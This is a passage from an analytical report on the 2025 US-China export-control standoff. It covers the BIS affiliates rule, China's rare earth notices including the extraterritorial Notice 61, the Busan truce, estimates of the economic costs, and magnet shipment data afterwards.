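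BIS forecast in the Federal Register that exporters would file just 245 extra licence applications a year. Both figures could be roughly right if most of the affiliates bought little from the United States, or if sellers dropped them rather than apply for licences that BIS would probably refuse. If BIS expected the second outcome, the rule imposed a much larger burden than the paperwork estimate suggests.

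### What it added to the chip controls

The rule changed little for the most advanced AI chips, which already needed a licence for China and many other countries. It mattered more for the equipment, parts and materials that chip plants buy, especially plants making older chips, which the 2022 controls had mostly not covered. Experts told GDN Online that these plants were among those likely to be affected.

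SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, shows how large the gap was. BIS listed the company and ten subsidiaries in December 2020 and two more subsidiaries in 2024. Several of its largest subsidiaries were still unlisted in 2025, according to The Wire China. SMIC had set up one of them, with $5 billion in registered capital, days before the 2020 listing, and two others, with a combined $10.5 billion, after it. The affiliates rule covered any of these in which SMIC and other listed parties held at least half. It also seemed to cover two private schools that SMIC owns in Beijing and Shanghai, the kind of result the rule's critics objected to.

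The affiliates rule also expanded the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to certain foreign-made goods. In December 2024 BIS had put sixteen organisations under a particularly strict version of the product rule. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes them as plants and research centres connected with Huawei, SMIC subsidiaries, and a maker of high-bandwidth memory. The affiliates rule extended this strict version to companies majority-owned by listed parties if at least one of the owners was among the sixteen. Kaniecki and colleagues pointed out that, similarly, even a tiny Huawei stake in a company that had crossed the 50 percent threshold could subject that company's foreign suppliers to the rule BIS had written for Huawei.

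The extension had limits. McGuire noted in November that key allies were exempt from the extraterritorial controls on chipmaking tools. McGuire wanted BIS to list every affiliate of China's leading chip and tool companies, but argued that controls on named buyers alone could not keep up with how quickly those companies built plants and restructured. A company could also try to escape the rule by selling shares until its listed owners held less than half. BIS warned that this would not help a company still acting as a front for a listed firm, but the restriction would apply only if the exporter knew or had reason to know about the arrangement.

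### China's six notices

On 9 October, the first working day after China's National Day holiday, MOFCOM published the six notices that make up the October 2025 rules, four of them jointly with the customs administration. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* (2025) and Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* (2025) list the notices as follows.

| Notice | What it controlled | Effective date |
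|---|---|---|
| 55 | Superhard materials, including synthetic diamond powder, wire saws, grinding wheels and some equipment for making diamond | 8 November |
| 56 | Equipment for processing rare earths and making magnets, plus ores and separation chemicals | 8 November |
| 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, with related alloys, compounds and products | 8 November |
| 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, cathode and graphite anode materials, and the equipment and technology to make them | 8 November |
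| 61 | Certain rare earth goods traded outside China, including foreign-made ones | 9 October for Chinese-made goods, 1 December for foreign-made |
| 62 | Rare earth technology and technical help | 9 October |

Notice 57 raised the number of controlled rare earths from seven to twelve, out of 17. The list excluded neodymium and praseodymium, as it had in April.

Notices 56 and 62 were probably more important in the long run, because they would make it harder for other countries to build their own supply chains. Notice 56 covered more than 20 types of equipment and the extractants that refineries use to separate rare earths from one another. Notice 62 covered the know-how, much of which China had already restricted in 2023 under its foreign trade law. The new notice went further by counting patent licensing, joint research, consulting and even employment as possible exports. It also barred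 Chinese citizens and companies from helping foreign rare earth plants without a licence. The American rule of October 2022 had placed a similar restriction on Americans who worked for advanced Chinese chip plants.

Notices 55 and 58 went beyond rare earths. Notice 55 covered synthetic diamond, which factories use in tools for precision machining and for making semiconductors and solar panels. Notice 58 covered rechargeable lithium-ion batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*. American and European carmakers depend heavily on Chinese battery materials, so China was threatening them through batteries as well as magnets.

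Besides issuing the six notices that day, MOFCOM put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars them from trading with or investing in China. Most worked in defence, but one was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see who made them. TechInsights had found parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and Geopolitechs links that finding to a US Commerce Department investigation of TSMC. The listing suggests that MOFCOM was thinking about American chip controls in particular when it prepared that day's measures.

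### A Chinese licence for goods made abroad

The most contentious document was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required foreign companies to get a licence from the ministry (MOFCOM) before sending certain rare earth goods from one foreign country to another. The goods were magnets containing samarium, dysprosium or terbium, parts that contained such magnets, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of metal that chip plants use to deposit thin films. A foreign-made item needed a licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. A second clause required licences based on the technology used to make the goods. The law firms CMS and Mayer Brown (2025) read this clause as covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, though an English translation from Georgetown University suggests that the goods would also have to use Chinese rare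 earths.

From 1 December, for example, a German supplier that built a Chinese dysprosium magnet into a motor part and sold the part to a carmaker in France would have had to apply to Beijing for permission, with Chinese as the governing language of its documents. It would also have had to send the carmaker a declaration that the same obligation now applied to the carmaker's own exports. MOFCOM would in principle have refused any application involving foreign military users. It would have decided case by case on goods used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with at least 256 layers, or to develop AI with potential military uses.

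Each part of this has an American counterpart. The value threshold corresponds to the "de minimis" rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. The technology clause corresponds to the foreign direct product rule, and the chip thresholds closely match the ones BIS had used against China. Notice 61 also had a 50 percent rule covering subsidiaries of anyone on China's control lists, though its text refers to a single parent's stake and does not provide for adding together the stakes of several owners.

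The American foreign direct product rule for chips covers goods because of the machines that made them, and only when BIS has specified the buyer, destination or use. Notice 61, which was modelled on that rule, mainly covered goods because of the material inside them, and it required a licence for exports to every country, including those with no part in the dispute. It was therefore broader than the American rule in the destinations it covered, but it applied to fewer products. It covered magnets, targets and the parts containing them, while the American rule can reach almost any advanced chip.

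Enforcement would probably have been harder for China too. A magnet inside a finished part does not show where its dysprosium came from, and Chinese customs officers never see a shipment from Germany to France. China's practical sanction would have been to stop supplying a company it caught breaking the rules, which works well only against firms that still need Chinese magnets. BIS has the same trouble tracing goods, but it can also fine foreign companies that do business in the United States.

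Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) described this as the first time China had imposed such controls on foreign-made rare earth goods. It was the first formal system, with a product list and a licensing procedure, but China had already tried to control trade outside its borders. In its December 2024 mineral ban, China threatened people abroad who passed Chinese materials on to Americans. South Korean media reported that in spring 2025 the Chinese government wrote to Korean manufacturers, demanding that they not sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors.

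Notice 61 also put pressure on chipmaking, the source of American leverage, because chipmaking tools depend on rare earth magnets. Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, contain magnets that must keep their strength when hot, and other chipmaking tools use samarium-cobalt magnets. Geopolitechs, citing an unnamed source familiar with the company, reported that the Dutch toolmaker ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

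### Whether China was answering the affiliates rule

According to Geopolitechs, a MOFCOM spokesperson called the affiliates rule "extremely egregious" and promised "necessary measures" about an hour after BIS issued it. Ten days later, China issued the October rules, which had their own 50 percent clause. Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, wrote that the American rule had started this round of tensions and that many people saw it as a way to gain leverage before the next talks.

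Ten days was too short a time to write the October rules from scratch. The National Day holiday took up eight of those days and left one full working day, 30 September. The notices contain long technical lists with customs codes and performance thresholds, and Notice 61 needed approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. China Daily (2025) quoted a ministry spokeswoman as saying that China had told other governments about the controls before announcing them. The legal power to license foreign-made goods dates from regulations of October 2024, and the letters to Korean companies show that officials were already using a similar power in the spring.

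Most of the text, then, very probably existed before 29 September, which rules out the idea that officials improvised the whole package in anger. China could still have prepared its notices with the affiliates rule in mind and held them until BIS acted, since the press had reported on the draft rule by June and a Commerce Department official had confirmed its existence. It could equally have prepared them for the end of the tariff truce on 10 November, or for whatever the United States did next. The drafting time does not show which of these explanations is correct.

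China's official explanations are consistent with reading the October rules either as ordinary export control policy or as a response to US restrictions. Notice 61 cites national security and does not mention the United States. On 9 October MOFCOM called such controls on dual-use goods common international practice, in a statement carried by SMM (2025). Three days later, in remarks reported in the Gansu government's *China defends rare earth export controls*, it again described the rules as a legitimate step in refining its own system and stressed the military uses of rare earths. It also complained that the United States had introduced a series of restrictions in the 20 days after Madrid, and mentioned that the affiliates rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. By then Trump had threatened new tariffs, so China had an obvious reason to present itself as the injured party.

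The other American steps explain less of China's October rules than its complaint implied, because only the affiliates rule fits both their timing and part of their content. BIS added 23 organisations in China to the Entity List on 12 September, by Geopolitechs' count, but that was two days before the Madrid talks opened. MOFCOM also protested about further additions made on 8 October, Washington time. China published its notices the next morning in Beijing, when it was still 8 October in the United States, so those additions came too late to have influenced them. The same is true of US sanctions on Chinese oil refineries and a proposal to stop Chinese airlines from crossing Russia on flights to America, both dated 9 October. Planned US port fees on Chinese ships were a more plausible grievance, and China announced matching fees on 10 October.

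China had probably prepared most of the package already and released it when it did because of the affiliates rule. The 50 percent clause may have been a late addition, since it would have been easy to insert. Either way, China could have responded with something much smaller, such as a few more blacklistings. Instead, it released nearly everything it had three weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet, and set most of it to take effect just before the tariff truce expired. Whatever provoked the release, its scale and timing indicate that China was preparing to bargain.

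Which side escalated depends partly on what the two sides had agreed in Madrid, and no published text settles that. If Bessent did promise no new restrictions, the affiliates rule broke the promise, and Geopolitechs raised the possibility that American agencies were pursuing conflicting aims. American officials could answer that the rule only made existing blacklists work as intended. That argument is harder to accept from China's point of view, because thousands of companies that could legally buy American goods on 28 September needed a licence to do so two days later. Still, China's response was far broader. The affiliates rule restricted sales to companies connected with listed parties, while China used Notice 61 to claim authority over manufacturers everywhere, most of which had no part in the dispute.

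MOFCOM tried to calm those manufacturers. It promised to approve all compliant applications for civilian use, and on 16 October it posted replies to Bessent and Greer that accused the United States of exaggerating the impact, according to Trivium China's *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025). The promise had limited value to companies that had waited for licences since April, and it left MOFCOM free to decide which applications were compliant.

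### Trump's threats of 10 October

Trump responded on Truth Social on 10 October. He complained that China was "becoming very hostile" and was sending letters around the world about controls on rare earth production, which he said would "clog" markets. He wrote that there now seemed to be no reason to meet Xi in South Korea. Later that day he announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, effective 1 November or sooner, and US export controls on all critical software from 1 November.

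The tariff would have raised American duties on Chinese goods back towards their April levels, which the two governments had abandoned within weeks. The software threat was newer, though it had a precedent in the letters BIS sent to three makers of chip design software in May and withdrew in July. Trump did not define critical software. A broad definition could have covered far more than chip design, including programs Chinese companies use in ordinary manufacturing and office work, and would have cut their American suppliers off from a large market.

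Trump's date fell a week before four of the Chinese notices were due to take effect, and a month before China would start requiring licences for foreign-made goods. On 10 October the affiliates rule, Notice 62 and the part of Notice 61 covering Chinese-made goods were already in force, and each side had three weeks to decide whether to carry out its remaining measures. In November both governments suspended their measures, and BIS (2025) stayed the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026.

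## October and November 2025: whether the threat produced the suspension

Trump's additional 100 percent tariff was due to start on 1 November, two days after he was to meet Xi in Busan. Before that meeting, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated with Bessent and Greer in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach basic consensuses on arrangements to address respective trade concerns* (2025), they discussed tariffs, fentanyl, farm trade, US measures against Chinese shipping, and export controls. They reached an outline agreement, which each government still had to approve.

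On American television that day, Bessent called the 100 percent tariff "effectively off the table" and said he expected China's threat of worldwide licensing to have gone as well (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Oct. 26, 2025*, 2025). He said Trump had threatened the tariff to give the negotiators leverage. When the interviewer asked whether the United States had made other concessions, such as dropping restrictions on chip exports, Bessent replied that American export controls had not changed.

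Four days later, after Trump and Xi had met on 30 October, Bessent told Fox Business that the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year "in return for" the suspension of China's rare earth licensing, Kharon (2025) reported. MOFCOM listed the same exchange among the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur talks, so the negotiators had probably settled at least its outline before Bessent's first interview. His earlier answer could have been literally true, because the rule was in force and the two presidents had approved nothing. But it suggested that each side was withdrawing a threat, when Washington was about to suspend a rule already in effect.

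The White House published a fact sheet on 1 November. China suspended the October rules on 7 November, the day before four of the six notices were due to take effect, and the BIS stay began on 10 November.

### What each side gave

The two governments released no joint text, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) noted. The following terms come from their separate announcements and the notices China issued to carry them out.

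| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October rules for a year, and its December 2024 mineral ban until 27 November 2026 |
| Fentanyl | Cuts its fentanyl tariff from 20 to 10 percent | Stops shipping certain chemicals to North America and restricts others worldwide |
| Other tariffs | Keeps 24 points of its "reciprocal" tariff suspended for another year and retains 10 | Ends extra tariffs on a range of US farm goods; keeps 24 points of its April tariff suspended and retains 10 |
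| Shipping | Suspends port fees and related measures for a year | Suspends its countermeasures for a year |
| Farm goods | None | Buys 12 million tonnes of US soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year in 2026–28 |
| Companies | None | Lifts or suspends blacklistings of US firms, and ends investigations of US chip companies |

The American cuts lowered the average US tariff on Chinese goods from about 57 to 47 percent, according to Morrison Foerster. The soybean tonnages come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). MOFCOM mentioned only expanding farm trade and gave no numbers. The White House also announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, calling this the "de facto removal" of all Chinese controls since 2023. MOFCOM made no such promise, and the April 2025 licensing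 regime stayed in force.

China suspended an older measure, the December 2024 mineral ban, while the United States kept the chip controls that had very probably prompted it.

The truce also dealt with Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other goods. Its majority owner is Wingtech, a Chinese firm on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule had covered Nexperia. The Dutch government tried to take control of the company in September, and China responded by blocking exports from its Chinese plants, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2025). China agreed at Busan to let those exports resume, according to the White House. Beijing therefore had a way besides rare earths to put pressure on foreign manufacturers that autumn.

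### The Blackwell question

No chip threshold changed at Busan, and neither government's announcement included such a change. The stay amended five parts of the US export regulations, but not the part that limits processing power and performance density, so a chip that needed a licence for China on 29 October still needed one on 10 November.

For a few days a different outcome had seemed possible. Blackwell was Nvidia's newest family of AI chips, far more powerful than anything the United States allowed China to buy. Trump had said in August that he might permit the sale of a Blackwell "enhanced in a negative way", with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. On the eve of the meeting he said he would discuss the chips with Xi, and Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

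After his talks with Xi, Trump told reporters that "we're not talking about the Blackwell," according to Hawkins in *Trump says Nvidia chip talks with Xi didn’t cover Blackwell*. He and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general terms, and he left the details to the company and the Chinese government, with the United States as "arbitrator or the referee". Greer described the Blackwells as among America's "crown jewels" and said they had not really been under discussion.

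Trump's advisers may have kept sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of his talks with Xi. TipRanks' *Top Trump aides opposed export of Nvidia Blackwell chips to China* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had wanted to raise the sales with Xi at Jensen Huang's request, but that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Greer and Lutnick opposed it. Congress was another obstacle. Within hours of the meeting, members of the House introduced a bipartisan bill that would make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Hawkins and Xiao (2025), in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China*, reported that worry about Blackwell was one of the main reasons for the bill.

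It is less clear how much China wanted the chips. The Brussels think tank Bruegel wrote that Beijing had pushed for access to the B30A, a Blackwell model, and that Trump appeared to have refused. But Chinese authorities were discouraging domestic companies from buying the H20, and Huang complained that week that China had blocked shipments of Nvidia chips that Washington had already licensed. He also said he had not applied to sell Blackwells there. China could have wanted the controls lifted on principle, or wanted only the better chips, while it steered its companies towards Huawei.

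This limits what Busan can prove about rare earth leverage. If China pressed hard for Blackwells and Trump refused, then the threat of October was too weak to win the best American chips. If China hardly asked, the threat was never put to that test. (In December Trump allowed sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200.)

### What the October rules would have cost

Published estimates of the damage from the October rules differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they measure different things. The IEA calculated that full implementation would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. Carmaking accounted for over $3 trillion of the total. These figures count the value of finished products that depend on rare earths and do not forecast how much production factories would lose.

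*Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a European Central Bank occasional paper by Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, estimates the loss from severe but partial Chinese restrictions lasting 18 months. That is long enough for Western factories to use up their stocks but too short for them to redesign their products. The paper uses three models. The simplest treats rare earths as an ingredient that factories can only partly replace. The second adds the effects on prices and spending across a whole economy, and the third traces shortages through supply chains from one country to another. In this scenario, US output falls by 0.3 to 0.6 percent. With a near-total ban and very little substitution, the loss rises to about 2 percent.

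In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, those percentages equal $90 billion to $180 billion a year in the main scenario and about $600 billion in the extreme one. The IEA's figure for the United States is about 5 percent of the economy. Aguilar and colleagues' own finding that industries reliant on rare earths make up 4 to 7 percent of US output is in line with that figure, which makes the two estimates easier to reconcile.

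A third estimate came out on 15 October, while the threat was still in place. Oxford Economics' *China flexes its rare earths dominance, again* (2025) estimated that even partial disruption could take about one percentage point off US growth over two years and 0.4 points off China's, and called this a lower bound. In Aguilar and colleagues' model, China instead gains in the short run because its producers profit from the scarcity. China fares better than the United States in both, which would have made the threat easier to believe.

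Which of these numbers came closest would have depended on how MOFCOM used its licences. It had promised to approve civilian applications, and Aguilar and colleagues doubt that China could sustain a strict ban, partly because a complete cut-off would drive customers to substitutes and weaken its leverage. However, Notice 57 also put holmium under licence in October, which closed off one of the workarounds magnet makers had found since April. Many had been using holmium to replace the restricted elements, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025).

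American negotiators did not have most of these figures in October, since the IEA and central bank estimates appeared later, but they had seen the factory stoppages that spring. Compared with those stoppages, the immediate harm from suspending the affiliates rule must have looked small. The rule's benefits were real but slow and hard to measure, whereas even a one in four chance of the lowest central bank estimate implies an expected loss of more than $20 billion a year.

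### Testing the causal claim

The two governments disagreed about much else that autumn, but both said that the United States had suspended its affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its October rules. Bessent's words matter more than an ordinary boast about a deal because American officials had long insisted that they did not bargain over security controls. MOFCOM's statement listed the two one-year suspensions in the same numbered item.

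The text of the stay supports the same conclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) finds no fault with the affiliates rule and gives no reason for suspending it. It provides for the whole rule to return unchanged on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau extends the stay. If the bureau had come to think the rule was too broad, it would more likely have narrowed it.

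BIS also suspended the rule for every country. Kharon had found in June that most of the subsidiaries such a rule would probably cover were in China or Russia, and Russia had no part in the truce. BIS's security case does not explain why it lifted the rule for subsidiaries of blacklisted Russian firms in the same week, which makes a quick political decision more likely than a considered review. This is weak evidence, though, because American exporters wanted relief everywhere and would have asked for a worldwide suspension.

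Lobbying by those exporters is the most serious rival explanation. On 3 October, six days before China published its notices, the National Foreign Trade Council, a lobbying group whose board includes Oracle, Amazon and Exxon Mobil, wrote to Trump asking him to suspend the rule immediately. *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports to China* (Alper, 2025) reported the council's claim that the rule had immediately halted billions of dollars of exports. The council also sent a formal comment to BIS on 29 October, the day before the Busan meeting (National Foreign Trade Council, 2025). It had therefore asked for the suspension that the administration later granted before China made its threat.

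But the administration left the rule in force throughout October despite the complaints, and BIS stated in the stay that it had not considered the public comments and would save them for later rule-making. Someone in the White House may still have read the lobby's letter, but it is hard to argue that the complaints were enough by themselves to produce the suspension. More probably they made the concession easier, since the companies that would normally protest against a policy reversal were relieved by this one.

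A senior US official told the Financial Times that China had delayed its controls because of the American tariff threat and pressure from other countries that depend on rare earths, according to Financial News. This could well be true, but it doesn't explain why the United States also retreated. If the tariff threat had been enough, Washington would not have needed to make concessions on the affiliates rule, tariffs and port fees. The threat may instead have limited the US concessions by giving China a reason to settle for suspension of the newest American control and leave the older ones alone. The negotiating record that could confirm this is not public.

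Trump's wish for a successful summit is harder to rule out as a cause. He wanted soybean sales and a settlement over the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and he had reportedly held BIS back during the summer partly to secure the meeting. China might have demanded the suspension of the affiliates rule even without the six October notices, and it could have slowed licences under the April regime again. The evidence that rare earth leverage as a whole produced the suspension is therefore stronger than the evidence that the six notices were necessary. Still, when Bessent described what the United States had received for suspending the rule, he named the suspension of rare earth licensing, not the soybeans or the summit.

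Aguilar and colleagues write that China's controls "effectively pressured the United States to return to negotiations". They do not test that claim, because their models take the controls as given and calculate only the economic effects. The evidence for it is the statements and timing of events in October and November. Based on that evidence, BIS very probably would not have suspended the rule that November without the Chinese threat.

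### Capitulation, swap or overreach

People who accept that much still disagree about who won. In a letter of 12 November released by Senator Wyden's office (2025), eight Democratic senators called the suspension a concession that earlier presidents would have refused. BIS had said publicly in September that the loophole was undermining national security, and nothing about the Chinese companies had changed six weeks later. The senators argued that the United States got very little from the truce, while blacklisted firms got a year to reorganise their holdings before the rule came back. They could have added that part of what the United States got was the removal of Chinese rules that did not exist when it issued its own.

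The precedent is the most worrying part of this argument. Morrison Foerster observed that the two presidents had rescheduled a published BIS rule that was not specific to China, which many saw as a break with past practice. Brookings' *What happened when Trump met Xi* called it a "pernicious precedent". The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump touted success of Xi meeting, but what did he actually get* that Xi had shown he could extort changes in US policy by threatening rare earth supplies. A Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) said China's October rules could cap new American export controls on chips.

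The senators overstated the immediate damage when they warned that the suspension put advanced American computing technology at risk, because the affiliates rule had added little to the controls on the most advanced AI chips. Brookings' comparison with January 2025, when China was buying soybeans and had no comparable rare earth regime, is also incomplete. The United States had imposed the tariffs it lowered at Busan earlier that year, and even after the cut they were higher than in January.

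Busan can be read as an even swap, in which each government suspended its newest control for the same period and kept the text ready for use. The United States suspended a measure that had been in force for six weeks and kept every chip rule from 2022, 2023 and 2024, while China's suspensions went back to measures from December 2024. The other terms were also roughly matched. Both sides made concessions on port measures, and the United States lowered its fentanyl tariff in return for Chinese action on the chemicals used to make the drug. Asia Society's *Trump and Xi Meet in Busan* noted that Beijing had insisted on something in return for every concession, unlike in the trade deal of Trump's first term. Bessent spoke of an "equilibrium" that could hold for 12 months.

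Although both sides suspended their rules for the same length of time, the United States probably gave up more. BIS had wanted the affiliates rule for its own sake, while China had probably released the October rules in order to bargain. If so, China may have lost nothing it wanted by withdrawing the threat, and it can make the threat again.

Bessent preferred the explanation that China had overreached. Notice 61 was broad enough to alarm European, Japanese, Korean and Indian manufacturers as well as American ones, and Bessent called the result "China versus the world". In a Financial Times interview summarised in MNI's *US To Secure Rare Earths In 2 Years, Sign China Deal Shortly* (2025), he said that China had made "a real mistake" and that the backlash had slightly alarmed its leaders. Trump signed critical minerals agreements with Malaysia, Thailand and Japan on the same trip. China then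 withdrew most of its package before it took effect.

China suspended the October rules for all countries, although only the United States had made concessions in return. This supports Bessent more than his own remarks do, because a purely bilateral deal could have exempted only American buyers and their suppliers. Beijing may have wanted to calm the Europeans and Asians too, though it may also have found a worldwide suspension simpler to administer.

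This account does not explain the US concession. If foreign anger and the tariff threat had already beaten China, the United States should have been able to keep the affiliates rule. OSW, a Polish research institute, concluded that Beijing regarded Busan as a success and became more convinced that assertive bargaining works. On the evidence of that autumn, China forced the exchange at Busan. China got the United States to reverse a rule already in effect, which is compellence in Schelling's sense, but it won no concessions on the older chip controls and had to suspend a ban of its own.

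The three accounts also imply different expectations for the year of the truce. If the United States had capitulated, BIS should have hesitated to issue any new control that China might retaliate against. If the two sides had made an even swap, the two suspensions should have lasted or lapsed together, with each side free to act elsewhere. If China had overreached, its customers should have moved quickly to other suppliers, and its next threat should have had less effect. Bessent predicted that the United States would have alternative supplies of rare earths within two years, a year longer than the truce.

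## What stayed in force after the Busan truce

After the Busan meeting, Trump declared that "all of the rare earth has been settled", according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. At most, that was true of the October rules, most of which had not yet taken effect. China kept the April 2025 licensing regime, which had halted production at car factories that spring. The United States kept all its export controls that predated the affiliates rule.

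| Country | Measure | Legal basis | Status after Busan | End of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | October 2025 rules | Notices 55–58, 61 and 62 of 2025 | Suspended from 7 November 2025 | 10 November 2026, later 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, with stricter graphite checks | Article 2 of Notice 46 of 2024 | Suspended from 9 November 2025 | 27 November 2026, later 27 January 2027 |
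| China | Ban on dual-use goods for US military users | Article 1 of Notice 46 of 2024 | Kept | None |
| China | April 2025 licensing regime | Notice 18 of 2025 | Kept | None |
| China | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | Notice 10 of 2025 | Kept | None |
| China | Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | 2023 controls | Kept | None |
| China | General licences for US buyers | White House fact sheet only | Ambiguous | None given |
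| US | Affiliates rule | BIS interim final rule of 29 September 2025 | Suspended from 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026, later extended |
| US | Entity List | US export regulations | Kept | None |
| US | Controls on chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools | BIS rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Kept | None |

Most of the Chinese side of this list comes from a client note by the law firm Pillsbury. The later Chinese dates come from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

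The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule through two sets of amendments, one removing it from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and the other restoring it on 10 November 2026. The rule would therefore return automatically unless BIS published a further notice extending the suspension. BIS could act quickly because the 2018 law behind its powers lets it change controls without first asking for public comment.

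China's suspensions also had fixed end dates, so its rules would have come back by default. But neither side's suspension legally depended on the other's. The BIS stay does not mention China's rules, and Pillsbury warned its clients that China might reactivate its controls early if relations worsened.

In 2025 China set its suspension of the mineral ban to end 17 days after its suspension of the October rules, and it kept that gap when it extended both suspensions a year later. The gap may be an accident of paperwork, but if the truce lapsed, China could bring back its worldwide rules first and still have the ban, which is aimed only at the United States, as leverage in the next round of talks.

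Suspending China's ban on mineral sales to the United States did very little for American weapons makers. The bar on military users stayed in force and covers every dual-use item, so a defence contractor still could not lawfully obtain Chinese gallium. Magnet makers benefited more from the suspension of Notice 57, which let them keep buying holmium as a substitute without a licence.

### What exporters still had to check

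During the suspension, American exporters could go back to checking customers' names against the lists. From 10 November 2025, for example, a seller could ship ordinary goods without a licence to the chip packaging company that is 55 percent owned by two blacklisted firms together, provided that BIS had not listed the company by name. SMIC's unlisted subsidiaries could buy again on the same terms.

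Ownership still mattered in some cases. A seller who knew that the goods were really meant for a listed parent still needed a licence. The Treasury's separate 50 percent rule for sanctioned parties stayed in place, since BIS had suspended only its own. BIS also announced that it would keep evaluating unlisted affiliates during the year, so a customer that an exporter had cleared in January could be on the Entity List by June.

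The return date was a problem for companies with long delivery times, because exporters need a licence when goods ship. A contract signed in spring 2026 for delivery that winter could fall under the restored rules. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, Egan, Fisch and colleagues advised companies to use the pause to find out who owned their customers, partly because the rule had broad support in both parties. Companies outside the United States faced a similar task under the Chinese controls, and Pillsbury advised clients to keep tracing the Chinese material in their products in case Notice 61 came back.

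### The general licences

The general licences that the White House had announced were to cover rare earths, graphite, antimony, gallium and germanium, and were meant to help American buyers and their foreign suppliers. MOFCOM did not mention the licences in its announcements in the days after the summit, as Pillsbury noted. The ministry was reportedly considering a "validated end-user" system instead, to ease exports to American companies that do not supply the military.

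On 4 December 2025 MOFCOM stated that it was issuing general licences and approving applications for civilian use. In *Divide and Rule?* (2026), the trade economist Simon Evenett draws on Financial Times reports to describe these licences. Each ran for one year and set a volume for each customer. The system applied to buyers with a record of past purchases, which favoured large producers and their regular clients. Smaller producers had to apply as before.

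Part of the disagreement may have come from the term "general licence". In American export law, a general licence is a public permission that anyone who meets its conditions can use, whereas MOFCOM grants its general licences to particular exporters and so still decides who gets how much. If American officials had their own version in mind, that would help explain why the White House called the promise a "de facto removal" of Chinese controls.

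European officials reported that China was approving about 75 percent of applications by December, up from 50 percent in October. A quarter of applications still went without approval, even though China was treating Europe comparatively well.

By the following spring Washington was claiming less. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the White House announced only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* noted that the announcement no longer included the earlier promise to "effectively eliminate" the controls, and took this as tacit acceptance of the licensing regime. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute in London read the text the same way. He told S&P Global (2026) that the list of elements was "curious",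 because China had never put neodymium under the April controls and he knew of no shortage of it.

### Magnets since Busan

No detailed public data show which firms received licences, so the best test of the truce is how much China shipped. Evenett compared Chinese customs figures for November 2025 to April 2026 with the average for the same months in the four previous years.

| Destination | Magnets received, tonnes | Change from four-year average |
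|---|---|---|
| World | 33,200 | +25% |
| European Union | 14,100 | +36% |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 4,590 | +22% |
| South Korea | 3,690 | +29% |
| United States | 3,060 | −9% |
| Japan | 1,400 | +50% |
| United Kingdom | 314 | −4% |

China sold more magnets worldwide than in any of the four earlier periods, but sold fewer to the United States than in any of them. The American shortfall is small, as Evenett notes, but it is more striking when compared with the European figure.

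The shortfall is larger in other comparisons. The August edition of *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026), a bulletin from the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, found that Chinese magnet exports to the United States from January to July 2026 were 16 percent below the same months of 2024. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) put shipments in the first seven months of 2026 at 20 percent below the 2022–24 average. In August shipments fell to 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

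The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* gives the steepest published figure, a fall of 22 percent between the twelve months to April 2026 and the twelve before. The later period starts in May 2025, when the United States received only 46 tonnes, so the figure mixes that spring's shortage with the effects of the truce. A shortfall of 10 to 20 percent is a fair summary of the period since Busan.

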